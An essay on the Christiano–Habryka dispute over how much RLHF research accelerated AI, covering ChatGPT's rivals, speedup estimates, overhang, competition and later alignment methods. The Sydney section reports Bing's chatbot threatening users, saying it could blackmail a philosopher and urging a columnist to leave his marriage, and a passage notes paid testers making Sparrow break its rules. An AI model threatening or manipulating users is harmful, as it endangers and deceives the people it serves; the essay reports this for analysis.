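Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where the post appeared, argued the opposite, calling RLHF roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots was that companies could not keep them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF allowed finer control over this than example conversations did. Christiano replied that the biggest problem was the chatbots' underlying models, which were far weaker than GPT-3.5.

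Habryka's first claim is too strong. Between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, OpenAI also improved the base model, added supervised training, and built a free chat website. Several other products from the same months had only some of these features.

| Product | Public from | RLHF | Free public chat | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-002 | March 2022 | No | No | Businesses used it, but it had no mass audience |
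| BlenderBot 3 (Meta) | August 2022 | No | Yes, in the US | Journalists mocked its replies |
| Galactica (Meta) | 15 November 2022 | No | Free demo, but not a chatbot | Meta closed the demo after three days |
| text-davinci-003 | 28 November 2022 | Yes | No | Businesses used it, but it had no mass audience |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Yes | Yes | About 100 million monthly users in two months |
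| Bing chatbot | February 2023 | Disputed | Yes, with a waiting list | Hostile replies, but Microsoft kept it running |

The closest comparison is between ChatGPT and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained both with RLHF, from models of the same generation, and released them two days apart. Only ChatGPT, a free chat website, drew a mass audience, so RLHF alone was not enough to attract one. The comparison cannot show whether RLHF was necessary, since both models had it. And text-davinci-003 had little chance to become popular on its own, because anyone curious could use ChatGPT instead.

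BlenderBot 3 suggests that a free chat page was not enough either. Meta opened the 175-billion-parameter chatbot, which could search the web, to people in the United States on 5 August 2022. Within days journalists were publishing conversations in which it repeated false claims about the 2020 election and insulted Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. Habryka could blame the training, since Meta had used no reinforcement learning, while Christiano could blame the base model, which was Meta's attempt to reproduce the original GPT-3 and so was a generation behind GPT-3.5. Both explanations fit, and nobody tested them by applying BlenderBot's training to OpenAI's newer model.

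Galactica is a poorer comparison. Meta trained it on scientific papers and reference works, and offered it as a tool for summarising research and writing encyclopedia-style articles. Scientists soon showed that it wrote confident nonsense with invented references. ChatGPT also invented references, but it stayed online. OpenAI had presented ChatGPT as a research preview, while Meta had promised help with science to people whose work involves checking facts. These different expectations could explain much of the difference in reception.

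Text-davinci-002 is the best test of whether a stronger model alone could have caused the boom. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 generation, and anyone who signed up for an OpenAI account could try it with some free credit on a web page called the Playground. It was available for eight months without drawing a mass audience. But the Playground was a blank text box meant for developers, and most people had no reason to look for it.

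Users disagreed about how much better ChatGPT was. One commenter on Christiano's post had run several small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, with unimpressive results, and found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out. Another user thought ChatGPT was about as good as text-davinci-003, but more annoying and with a worse interface. If both were right, the big improvement came between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, when OpenAI added RLHF. But OpenAI may have made other changes then too, and these are only two people's impressions.

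Surprise at how far the technology had come probably explains why ChatGPT spread so fast. This is compatible with the other explanations, because a chatbot can astonish people only if it is good enough and easy enough to reach. The record has almost no examples of a strong model on a free chat page without RLHF, though Bing's chatbot may have been one.

### Sydney

Within days of the Bing launch, people were sharing conversations in which the chatbot threatened and insulted them. It insisted to one user that the year was still 2022. It told the philosopher Seth Lazar that it could blackmail him, and it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and urged him to leave his marriage. It sometimes called itself Sydney, an internal codename. Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* had noted at the launch that Microsoft would not name the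 underlying model and said only that it was more advanced than the one behind ChatGPT.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen proposed that Sydney was an early version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had fine-tuned on sample dialogues without RLHF, because it had little time and RLHF is hard to set up. Sydney tended to repeat itself, as base models typically do. Its conversations also got worse as they went on, and a model that has only learned to imitate can drift further and further from its examples once a conversation turns strange.

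Habryka took this as new evidence for his side, arguing that if Gwern was right, Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF and produced an "economically unviable" chatbot. He predicted that Microsoft would need RLHF to fix it. Another commenter thought Microsoft had trained Sydney badly, since text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA did not repeat themselves in that way despite having no RLHF.

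Gwern was right that Bing ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft confirmed in March 2023. The evidence about how the model was trained is mixed.

The best support for Gwern's account is a Wall Street Journal report from June 2023. According to Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses*, OpenAI had advised Microsoft to go slowly with GPT-4 in Bing. The Journal's sources said OpenAI had warned about releasing a version without more training, and that reducing inaccurate or bizarre answers would take time. But "more training" could mean more supervised examples as easily as RLHF. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, wrote on Twitter in March 2023 that new chat modes used "differently fine-tuned and RLHFed models", among other changes. His tweet shows that Bing used RLHF a few weeks after the launch, but not whether it did from the start.

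A long magazine account from late 2023, based largely on interviews with Microsoft executives, says that Microsoft used RLHF. It describes hundreds of workers questioning the company's version of GPT-4 and choosing the better of two answers, and it places this description before its account of late 2022. Gwern suspects that the executives or the journalist mixed up the order, and that the human feedback came after Sydney had embarrassed the company. He also allows that Microsoft may have used RLHF before the launch but done it badly. No public document shows which explanation is right. It is reasonable to think that Sydney had less or worse RLHF than ChatGPT, but people who cite it as a chatbot without any RLHF are relying on a guess.

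Even if the guess is correct, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways that could have caused the trouble. Sydney searched the web during conversations, so when people asked it about itself, it found news stories and posts about its own worst replies, and these became part of the text it was continuing. Parakhin also described a fault in how the software marked who had said what. After a long argument, the model could begin predicting what the angry user would say next. Most people sent only one to three messages per conversation, so the team had barely tested long ones.

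Some of the personality was deliberate. Parakhin told the podcast Latent Space in 2026 that his team had put a lot of effort into shaping it and had drawn on his earlier work on a digital assistant at the Russian company Yandex. He said they had learned that a chatbot should be polite but slightly edgy, because that draws people in. RLHF rewards whatever the developers ask people to prefer, so more of it might have made the chatbot edgier.

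Sydney also predated the OpenAI model it ran on. Microsoft told The Verge in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chatbot called Sydney in India in late 2020, using earlier models. Parakhin said that the first version ran on Megatron-Turing, a model Microsoft built with Nvidia, and that some people had complained even then that the bot was gaslighting them. If he remembers correctly, part of the problem came from Microsoft's design rather than from anything missing in GPT-4's training. Mollman's (2023) *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* reported that the newer version had also rattled users months before its launch. One of them posted on Microsoft's support forum in November 2022 that the bot had told them reporting its behaviour was useless.

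Microsoft's first repairs were to limit each conversation to five exchanges and to change the hidden instructions that the model received with every prompt. Neither involved retraining. Microsoft said it set the limit because "conversational drift" could make answers repetitive, unhelpful or inconsistent with the intended tone. The restrictions angered many users, and Microsoft later raised the limit to 30 exchanges.

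So Habryka was at least partly right about the repair, since Microsoft was using RLHF by March, but "economically unviable" goes too far. In 2016 Microsoft shut down an earlier chatbot, Tay, within a day of release because it was posting racist messages on Twitter. In 2023, with Google about to release a competitor, Microsoft kept Bing's chatbot open. How much bad behaviour a company will accept evidently depends on what it would lose by waiting. RLHF probably made running a public chatbot less risky by reducing the number of embarrassing replies, but Sydney's case does not show that companies needed RLHF to run one.

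### Who else had RLHF by late 2022

At least two other laboratories had trained language models with RLHF before ChatGPT came out. Anthropic published its helpful and harmless assistant in April 2022. DeepMind, owned by Google's parent company, published GopherCite in March 2022 and Sparrow that September. GopherCite answered factual questions and supported its answers with quotations from web pages. Sparrow was a general chatbot with a list of rules, such as not giving medical advice and not pretending to be human. People DeepMind paid to try to make Sparrow break these rules succeeded 8% of the time. DeepMind's original dialogue model, which was not trained with RLHF, broke the rules about three times as often.

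Neither laboratory released its chatbot to the public that year. Anthropic had finished training a first version of Claude by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to set off a race. DeepMind's Sparrow stayed a research project. Google's parent company had a chatbot trained with RLHF two months before ChatGPT came out, so Google did not lack the method. OpenAI differed from the other two mainly in its willingness to release a flawed system to the public.

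The three laboratories that had the method did not discover it independently, since all three had ties to the small group that began the work in 2017. Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, both co-authors of the 2017 paper, founded Anthropic in 2021. DeepMind researchers had also co-written that paper, so DeepMind did not get the method from OpenAI. But Geoffrey Irving, who had started OpenAI's language work, later moved to DeepMind and co-authored both GopherCite and Sparrow.

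Habryka treated this as evidence that RLHF was hard to replace. He said that no capabilities-focused laboratory had set up its own RLHF pipeline except Anthropic, which he excluded because so many of its staff came from OpenAI. He did not mention DeepMind, but it would hardly have counted, since he wanted a team with no connection to Christiano's organisations or opinions.

Christiano answered that someone else at OpenAI would have done it. According to the podcast episode *John Schulman (OpenAI Cofounder)*, Schulman led the creation of ChatGPT and was an author of PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm used in InstructGPT. Christiano expected that a reinforcement learning specialist who turned to language models after GPT-3 would have tried RLHF or something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman cared about safety too, and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully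 that it would speed up commercialisation. Christiano doubted this because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

The lack of an independent team is weaker evidence than it seems, because OpenAI and DeepMind published the basic method in 2017 and nobody had to discover it again after that. There was also related work outside those two labs. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone at the University of Texas were training simple agents on human ratings by 2008. In 2019 Natasha Jaques and colleagues, working at MIT and Google, used reinforcement learning to improve chatbots from signs that people were enjoying real conversations, such as positive language. Neither project showed how to build ChatGPT, but researchers with no plan to align powerful AI were moving in that direction.

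Instruction tuning without reinforcement learning was much more widespread. Google described FLAN in September 2021, and BigScience, an open collaboration organised by Hugging Face, released T0 a month later. The Allen Institute for AI followed in April 2022 with Tk-Instruct, trained on more than a thousand kinds of task. All three groups fine-tuned a language model on existing tasks rewritten as instructions. These groups and OpenAI all trained models to follow instructions within about eight months, so companies would very likely have had such models by 2022 even if no one had worked on RLHF.

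Models trained on public collections of tasks were not close to being ChatGPT because, as the InstructGPT study found, those tasks look little like what customers ask for. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since 2020, so it knew what customers asked for and could train on their prompts. A rival could have copied the training method from a paper, but would have needed its own users to get similar prompts.

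LaMDA came closer to a real substitute. Google had crowdworkers rate its replies for qualities such as safety and interest, and trained the model to predict those ratings. For each message, LaMDA generated several replies, threw out those that scored badly for safety and sent the best of the rest. This used human judgement to avoid bad answers without reinforcement learning. But Google built LaMDA for a different purpose from ChatGPT. According to a summary of his interview in TwinMind's *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, Schulman has described Google's chatbots as more specialised systems that took on personas and were used for fun rather than for jobs such as rewriting code.

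Meta's later work gives some idea of what a company less attached to RLHF would have done. In July 2023, less than eight months after ChatGPT, Meta released Llama 2 with chat versions trained on more than a million human comparisons. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) wrote in the Llama 2 paper that many of them had at first preferred supervised examples and thought reinforcement learning was unstable and rather obscure. They changed their minds when it proved highly effective for its cost. Left to themselves, they would probably have started with supervised examples and adopted RLHF later. But by 2023 they had OpenAI's and Anthropic's papers to work from and ChatGPT's sales to justify the expense, so the gap between ChatGPT and Llama 2 is a poor guide to how long they would have taken to change their minds without that help.

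## What the participants estimated, and why they disagree

Paul Christiano published *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* on 25 January 2023, eight weeks after ChatGPT came out. He defended his RLHF work from 2017 to 2020 and doubted that it had sped up AI much. He wrote that imitation worked nearly as well as RLHF and that companies had cruder ways to fix the obvious problems. He also argued that safety researchers probably accounted for only a small part of the field's progress, because they were few and were not trying to speed it up.

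Oliver Habryka replied that he was very confused by this, so soon after ChatGPT's success. For two years he had been telling people that RLHF was removing a commercial bottleneck. He guessed that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, and that RLHF deserved most of the credit. The two of them then tried to estimate how many weeks the $10 billion would speed up AI development.

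### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano first objected that one could attribute an effect this large to too many things, including OpenAI's existence, Microsoft's willingness to invest, GPT-3's release, and Google's early decision not to scale up its language models aggressively. Added together, these effects would far exceed all the variation in AI investment. He also thought a lump sum was the wrong measure. If investors were going to discover language models anyway, ChatGPT only led them to invest sooner, and its effect should be measured by how much money they invested early and how much earlier they invested it.

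Habryka answered with rough figures for the whole industry. He put AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. About $100 billion of this went to startups and other new organisations, and the rest stayed inside companies such as Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could vary by about 50% from year to year, and that about half of this variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion, depended on how well products did. ChatGPT's $10 billion was 8% to 20% of that amount.

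Christiano then corrected the method in Habryka's favour. When causes are independent, their variances add, and variance grows with the square of the effect. Suppose AI investment has a standard deviation of $100 billion. A hundred independent causes, each pushing it up or down by $10 billion, would produce that spread, because 100 × 10² = 100². Each cause then accounts for only 1% of the variance, so one cause can have a $10 billion effect even if many others, including the ones on Christiano's list, have effects just as large.

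Christiano had also been thinking of a much narrower total. Ten billion dollars is 2% to 5% of Habryka's total, and Christiano said he was probably happy to agree with that. He guessed that a lasting rise of this size would bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and that a one-year rise would bring it forward by less than a week. Allowing for ChatGPT's other effects, he estimated that its release brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks in total.

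Habryka thought eight to sixteen weeks was closer. He expected the money ChatGPT attracted to go more directly towards powerful AI than most AI investment does, so he weighted it three to five times as heavily. He also allowed for an unlikely case in which ChatGPT made a huge difference to the race.

| Quantity | Estimate | Whose estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Extra AI investment caused by ChatGPT | $10 billion | Habryka |
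| All AI investment in 2023 | $200–500 billion | Habryka |
| ChatGPT's addition to the total | 2–5% | Christiano, using Habryka's figures |
| Speedup if investment stays 2–5% higher | 1–2 weeks | Christiano |
| Speedup if it is 2–5% higher for one year | Under 1 week | Christiano |
| Speedup from releasing ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | Christiano |
| Speedup from releasing ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | Habryka |
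| RLHF's part of Habryka's speedup | At least 4–8 weeks | Neither; half of Habryka's figure |
| Speedup from Christiano's own work, 2017–2020 | A few days | Christiano, in a later footnote |

### Where the gap comes from

By the end, Christiano and Habryka agreed on the $10 billion and roughly on its share of the total. Neither of them multiplied Christiano's one to two weeks by Habryka's weights, but doing so gives three to ten weeks. The weighting therefore explains most of the difference between their ChatGPT estimates. The rest, a factor of about two, must come from the unlikely case and from Habryka's expectation that extra investment now would lead to more later.

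How heavily to weight the money depends on which investments the total includes. Another commenter thought Habryka's total was far too high. If four big technology companies each invested $50 billion, and every new employee cost $300,000 in salary and twice that in equipment, each company would be hiring about 55,000 people, when their existing workforces were only 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter guessed $50 billion for the major companies together. If that smaller pool is the money that matters for powerful AI, $10 billion is 20% of it, and at Christiano's rate of a week or two for every 2% to 5%, the speedup is eight to ten weeks. This probably overstates the effect, because each extra dollar buys less progress than the last. Still, Habryka could have reached his answer without an unusual multiplier, by leaving out money that had little to do with powerful AI.

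Habryka and Christiano disagree much more about RLHF than about ChatGPT, because Habryka gave RLHF at least half the credit for ChatGPT's impact and Christiano gave it very little. If Christiano's view means a tenth of the credit, his estimate of one to four weeks for ChatGPT becomes about one to three days for RLHF. Half of Habryka's estimate for ChatGPT is four to eight weeks. On those assumptions, their estimates differ about sixfold for ChatGPT and nearly thirtyfold for RLHF.

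John Schulman has since given the best evidence on how much credit RLHF deserves. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024 that an outsider able to fine-tune GPT-3.5 could have made something "decently close" to ChatGPT without reinforcement learning. He said one round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because it is hard to train a model to fit even excellent answers that it would not have produced itself. People would have had to edit the model's own answers and retrain it several times, which he considered "non-trivial" and a bit more like reinforcement learning.

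Schulman also credited the chat format. OpenAI had been asking labelers to judge whether a model completed a text helpfully, which was an unclear task for both the labelers and the model. People already had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk, so conversations were easier to label, and the chat model developed a more coherent personality and became better at recognizing its own limits. A supervised model trained on the same conversations would have had some of this advantage too.

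Given Schulman's account, Habryka's "at least half" looks too high as an estimate of quality, and Christiano's "nearly as well" seems to understate the work required. The substitute would have needed several rounds of feedback on the model's own answers, and most companies hadn't built a process for that in 2022. Schulman's account also leaves open whether OpenAI would have dared to release the substitute, since a chatbot's average quality is a poor guide to its worst replies.

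GPT-4's schedule roughly limits how much ChatGPT's release could have sped up powerful AI. Schulman said that GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before ChatGPT came out, so ChatGPT's success cannot have sped up that training. Christiano expected the public to notice AI's progress by the time GPT-4 came out, and OpenAI announced it 104 days after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have caused the same excitement on the same date without ChatGPT, cancelling ChatGPT would have delayed that excitement by 15 weeks, and powerful AI by at most about the same amount. Christiano's estimate then implies that the industry would have made up most of the lost time, while Habryka's implies that it would have made up at most half.

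But the excitement might not have been the same. Schulman said that the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 were sometimes amazing, but they also made things up and occasionally gave unhinged answers. OpenAI might have taken longer to release a GPT-4 chatbot if it had not already run ChatGPT for three months.

Christiano added the footnote in the last row of the table long after publishing the post, because readers had interpreted him very differently. He guessed that his RLHF work and early language model training had made him one of the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, though not one of the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent during those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

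The footnote is about one person, however, while Habryka was estimating the effect of a method that a whole team developed. Half of Habryka's ChatGPT estimate is four to eight weeks. If ten people had each saved four days, the total would be 40 days, which is within that range. Contributions to a shared project can't simply be added together, because colleagues can often replace one another. Still, Christiano's few days and the weeks implied by Habryka's estimate are closer than they sound.

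### Whether someone else would have done it

Christiano argued that RLHF becomes more commercially important as models improve, but that this makes it more certain that someone would develop it. Habryka, however, remembered that before ChatGPT, people who defended work on RLHF had told him it was valuable partly because it probably would not happen otherwise. If they were right, they could not also excuse its commercial effects by saying that others would have done it.

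Christiano replied that he had never thought RLHF would not happen. He had wanted to do it sooner so that researchers could start on the next problem, and to steer people towards a clean method with an adjustable reward rather than a collection of hacks. Another commenter argued that the work either made no difference, because others would have developed RLHF anyway, or did harm. Christiano answered that most science only makes things happen sooner, and that the same reasoning would make scaling up language models harmless. One still has to compare the harm with the benefit.

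He can consistently claim a large benefit and a small harm if the two began at different times. Safety researchers could use RLHF from 2017, but it had little commercial value until there were strong base models to apply it to. If Christiano's team had not developed RLHF and a company had done so in 2022, safety researchers would have lost five years of work with the method, and chatbots might have been delayed by a few months. This defence works only if someone else would have been ready to develop RLHF by about 2022 without drawing on the earlier research.

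Christiano's candidate was Schulman, whose later account supports Christiano on timing. Schulman said that GPT-2 had not quite convinced him and that he moved his team to language models only after GPT-3 came out in 2020. That left Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, more than two years to find RLHF or something like it before ChatGPT's actual release date. But his colleagues had already shown that RLHF worked on language models, so his choices cannot show how quickly he would have found it alone.

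According to TeamDay's *John Schulman*, Schulman also said after leaving OpenAI that, with full hindsight, a few people could have reached GPT-3.5's level in 2018 or 2019. If so, the industry took three or four years longer than it had to because it lacked know-how rather than money, which counts against the idea that the field finds useful methods promptly. A published method could then speed up AI by much more than estimates based on its effect on investment would suggest.

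Christiano's point about the small number of safety researchers is also weaker than it looks. It is a good guide to the effect of typical safety research, but people are arguing about RLHF because it turned out to be one of the most commercially successful pieces of safety research ever done. Habryka made a similar point about ChatGPT. The effects of products vary enormously, so the most successful one may have had a much larger effect than a typical one would suggest.

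Christiano volunteered what he considered the strongest argument that his work had little impact. Most of the follow-up research RLHF was meant to enable did not work well with GPT-3 and began to work only with later models. He had expected debate and related methods to give interesting results with a mid-sized version of GPT-3, and he was off by about two orders of magnitude. Safety researchers could therefore have waited for someone else to develop RLHF and spent the time on ideas that worked with small models. If that is right, the five-year head start was much less useful than it seemed in 2017, and the defence based on timing is much weaker.

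Christiano traced the dispute to a persistent difference in outlook. He tends to think that fundamentals drive technology, while Habryka puts more weight on accident and individual decisions. This explains why the same facts changed their views so little. Christiano thought ChatGPT closed a gap between what models could do and what people thought they could do, which would have closed soon anyway, but Habryka saw it as a large event that might have gone differently.

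### Safety researchers and the scaling of language models

Christiano thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, because the bigger argument for harm was that safety-minded people had helped train language models at all. He did not quantify this, but Habryka's estimates point the same way. Habryka guessed that the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had raised AI investment more than the step from GPT-3.5 to ChatGPT had.

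RLHF and scaling are difficult to separate, because RLHF was one of the reasons for scaling. In a conversation among Anthropic's founders, Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI, said the "whole reason" for scaling up language models was that the existing ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. His fellow founder Chris Olah said the safety team Amodei started at OpenAI also did the scaling work partly because it thought forecasting AI trends would make people take safety seriously, and Amodei agreed.

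Nick Joseph of Anthropic told 80,000 Hours that several of the company's future founders had found that language models improve very predictably with more computing power. He said this gave OpenAI the confidence to train GPT-3, which was expensive by the standards of the time.

If Amodei's account is right, counting only the improvement that RLHF made to ChatGPT leaves out a possibly larger harm, because the plan to align language models using human feedback would also deserve some of the credit or blame for GPT-3. How much depends on how soon someone else would have scaled up language models. Christiano pointed out that the first steps had nothing to do with alignment. Language researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of network behind modern language models, and Alec Radford at OpenAI showed that it worked well when trained to predict text. Once both results were published,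 a company with enough computing power could have tried a bigger model. "Whole reason" is also a strong phrase for a decision that OpenAI's other leaders had to support, since they may have had other motives.

*Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023) extended the charge to practical alignment work in general. Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, called such work extremely accelerationist because it makes AI more attractive to customers, investors and governments. He wrote that if ChatGPT had behaved like Microsoft's Tay, AI would still get minor mentions on page 19 of the New York Times. He admired Christiano's post but thought it only partly faced up to how much the work would hasten dangerous systems. Christiano's footnote was partly a response to this.

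OpenAI was already selling supervised models, though, so a chatbot like Tay was not the realistic alternative to ChatGPT. Nielsen is asking what would have happened if nobody had made chatbots behave, while Christiano is asking what would have happened if OpenAI had used a somewhat worse method. Nielsen could be right about alignment work as a whole even if RLHF's own contribution was a matter of days. But a researcher choosing a career, or a funder choosing a field, may reasonably care about that broader question.

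### Overhang

Even if RLHF did speed up AI, Christiano doubts that holding it back would have gained much useful time. Without it, he argues, people would have underestimated AI for longer, so progress would have been slower at first, then faster and more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Later increases in spending would also have started from a lower level. He would much rather the first transformative models cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a company that has spent only $1 billion can still scale up very quickly.

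The timing matters to him because he expects most of the effective safety work to happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Very little work on reducing AI risk was done in a typical week of 2018, so he thinks that bringing a ChatGPT-style awakening forward by a week did no major harm and may even have been good. A week shortly before AI becomes dangerous would be worth much more.

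A small formula shows what this argument depends on. Suppose that holding back a method delays AI by D weeks early on, that the industry later recovers a share c of the delay, and that a week in the later period is worth v times as much as an early one. The net gain, measured in early weeks, is

D × (1 − c × v)

If the delay is ten weeks, the industry recovers 80% of it, and all weeks are worth the same, the gain is two weeks. If a late week is worth twice as much as an early one, the delay instead loses six weeks. If late weeks are worth twice as much but the industry recovers only 20%, the gain is six weeks. Christiano gave no values for the share recovered (c) or the relative value of a late week (v), but he said that, in expectation, these effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down.

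The share recovered is probably the weaker part of the argument, because companies need years to build data centres and train specialists, even if investors change their minds in a day. The commenter who doubted Habryka's total similarly argued that large companies could hardly put so much money to use so quickly. This limits both how much ChatGPT could speed things up and how quickly the industry could make up for a delay.

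The argument fits RLHF better than it fits scaling. RLHF mostly made existing abilities easier to use, so without it those abilities would have remained as an overhang that someone could discover later. Training a larger model creates new abilities, which don't exist to be discovered if nobody trains it. ChatGPT did both indirectly. It used up overhang by showing people what models could already do, but the money it brought in for larger models went toward creating new abilities instead.

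Christiano also can't combine his overhang argument with his replaceability argument at full strength. If GPT-4 would have alerted everyone 15 weeks later, a large overhang hardly had time to build up. The overhang could have been large if RLHF would have taken years to replace, but then the delay could have been large too. Either argument can reduce the net harm, but a reader should not subtract both from the same estimate.

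He also objects more generally that it seems unwise to slow AI down by avoiding work that makes it do what people want. He compares this to lobbying against improvements to the tax code so that taxes stay painful and the public opposes new ones. That might help someone whose only goal is lower taxes, but it makes the taxes people pay more costly to society.

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) uses the idea of an overhang to argue against alignment work. He thinks the main danger of superintelligent AI is the power it would give people to make catastrophic weapons, whether or not the AI stays under control. He argues that alignment makes AI safe enough to sell in the short term, so the technology advances while dangerous capabilities build up largely unseen, faster than institutions can learn to deal with them. In Christiano's account, a popular chatbot reduces the overhang by showing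 people how capable models are, whereas in Nielsen's it makes the overhang worse because its polite behavior hides what the model could do in other hands. Both effects could happen at once, since the public can learn that AI writes good essays without learning how much it could help someone build a weapon.

### Competitors

Christiano asked whether new competitors might matter more than shortening timelines by weeks. Habryka said new competitors worried him most, apart from shorter timelines. He thought Google and Microsoft would be less careful than the laboratories then leading the field, and that regulation would be much harder once both were committed to AI. Another commenter thought regulation could become easier, because large companies often favour rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot, and because a series of startling AI products might make the public want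 regulation.

Christiano told the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023 that most of the harm from AI ultimately comes from lots of people being able to develop it. In his account, a developer that doubts its own system may release it anyway because others are being more reckless, and competition also makes it very hard to switch AI off after something goes wrong.

We can compare the two kinds of harm using estimates Christiano gave in December 2022. In a discussion published by the AI safety company Conjecture, he guessed that concern about AI would delay its development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical case where things looked bad. Conjecture's Gabriel Alfour agreed, and said much of this delay was because the leading laboratories were worried about the risks.

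If the race after ChatGPT made such a delay ten percentage points less likely, the expected loss would be 9 to 18 days for the shorter delay and five to ten weeks for the longer one. The ten-point figure is only illustrative, since nobody in the exchange estimated it. Christiano estimated one to four weeks for the whole release, so even a modest effect on companies' willingness to slow down could lose as much time as the direct speedup. The lost time would also come late, when he thinks safety work is most productive.

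ChatGPT may not have added much competition, since Microsoft and Google would probably have entered the market soon anyway. But it may have brought in startups and foreign companies that would otherwise have waited. RLHF is responsible for only part of this effect, because it deserves only part of the credit for ChatGPT. Still, the added competition is a better argument that RLHF did serious harm than the count of weeks is.

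### How far to trust the participants

Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in it. Christiano was judging several years of his own work. Habryka had been warning about RLHF's commercial effects since before ChatGPT, so a large effect would prove him right. Amodei runs a company that sells language models, and saying he scaled them up for safety makes his career look more consistent.

The participants' testimony is most useful on what they did and when. Schulman knows when he turned to language models, and Amodei knows why his team wanted bigger ones. But neither could observe what would have happened without RLHF. Expertise helps in estimating that, but even an insider's estimate in weeks is still a judgement, and Christiano called the figures for his own influence wild guesses.

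Some of their statements deserve extra weight because they went against the speakers' own interests. Schulman, a reinforcement learning specialist, said that a supervised method could have come close to ChatGPT. Christiano admitted that he had badly misjudged when the follow-up research would start working, and offered critics what he considered a better argument than the one they were making.

Habryka recalled that before ChatGPT, Christiano had thought RLHF unlikely to have such a large commercial effect, because if it were likely to, more people focused on capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka added that he might be misremembering and suggested looking through their old comments. Christiano restated his position without confirming Habryka's recollection. Neither quoted a forecast written before ChatGPT, which would have been better evidence than their later recollections.

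Nielsen argued more broadly in 2025 that people who work on safety at a major laboratory are likely to hold roughly the beliefs that suit the market, because the market helps determine who gets those jobs. He added that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had probably made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, and that he desperately hoped he was wrong. Such selection is a good reason not to treat agreement among a laboratory's staff as independent confirmation. It can't show that any particular estimate is too low, and it applies less directly to Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021. According to his website, he heads the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and is a technical adviser to the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

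OpenAI could settle part of the argument if it tested a supervised version of ChatGPT against the RLHF version before the launch. The results would show how much worse the supervised version was, and how often each version gave replies that would have made the company hesitate to launch it.

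## What safety research gained from RLHF

Even a speedup of several weeks could have been worth it if RLHF gave safety researchers something they needed, and Christiano argued that it did. He thought people could hardly work on the harder problems of alignment until someone had built the basic solution and seen where it failed, and that more ambitious proposals reuse its parts. He also thought that building RLHF taught safety researchers how to turn ideas into working systems. That skill is hard to measure from outside, but published work gives better evidence of what they built next and what they learned about RLHF's failures.

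### Methods built from the same parts

Constitutional AI is the most successful of these later methods. It replaces some of the human judgements in RLHF with those of a language model that follows written principles. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (*Constitutional AI*, 2022) started with an assistant that Anthropic had trained by RLHF only to be helpful, and gave it prompts meant to provoke harmful answers. When asked for help breaking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then told it to criticise and rewrite its answer, and the new answer advised against the break-in. They wrote 16 principles to guide the rewriting, picked one at random for each rewrite, and fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers.

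The next stage was RLHF with a language model, instead of people, judging harmlessness. The fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt, and the judging model chose between them according to one of the principles. This gave 182,831 comparisons. The researchers added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, trained one reward model on both sets, and ran reinforcement learning as usual.

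Crowdworkers judged the assistant trained with Constitutional AI less harmful than one trained on human judgements of harm, and it almost never dodged a sensitive question. But the test favoured it, because Anthropic told these workers to prefer answers that explained the assistant's objections, whereas the workers who supplied the older assistant's training data had rewarded evasive answers. Too much Constitutional AI training also produced an assistant that lectured users or told them they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

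Anthropic used this kind of AI feedback in a commercial product, its Claude 2 chatbot. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports that the chatbot's reward model learned from human judgements of helpfulness and AI judgements of harmlessness.

In recursive reward modelling, people remain the judges but have help from AI assistants. To score a long technical report, for example, they could have one assistant check its calculations and another its references, then use the findings to decide on a score. *AI Alignment* (2023) explains that the first assistant learns from human feedback alone, and that each trained system then helps to evaluate the next one on a harder task. The method relies on answers being easier to evaluate than to produce. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, which proposed the method, warns that success is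 not guaranteed.

In debate, the reward comes from a human's verdict on the AI systems' arguments. The first experiment, in *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), used no language and replaced the human judge with an image classifier. Two agents competed to convince the classifier, which was given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

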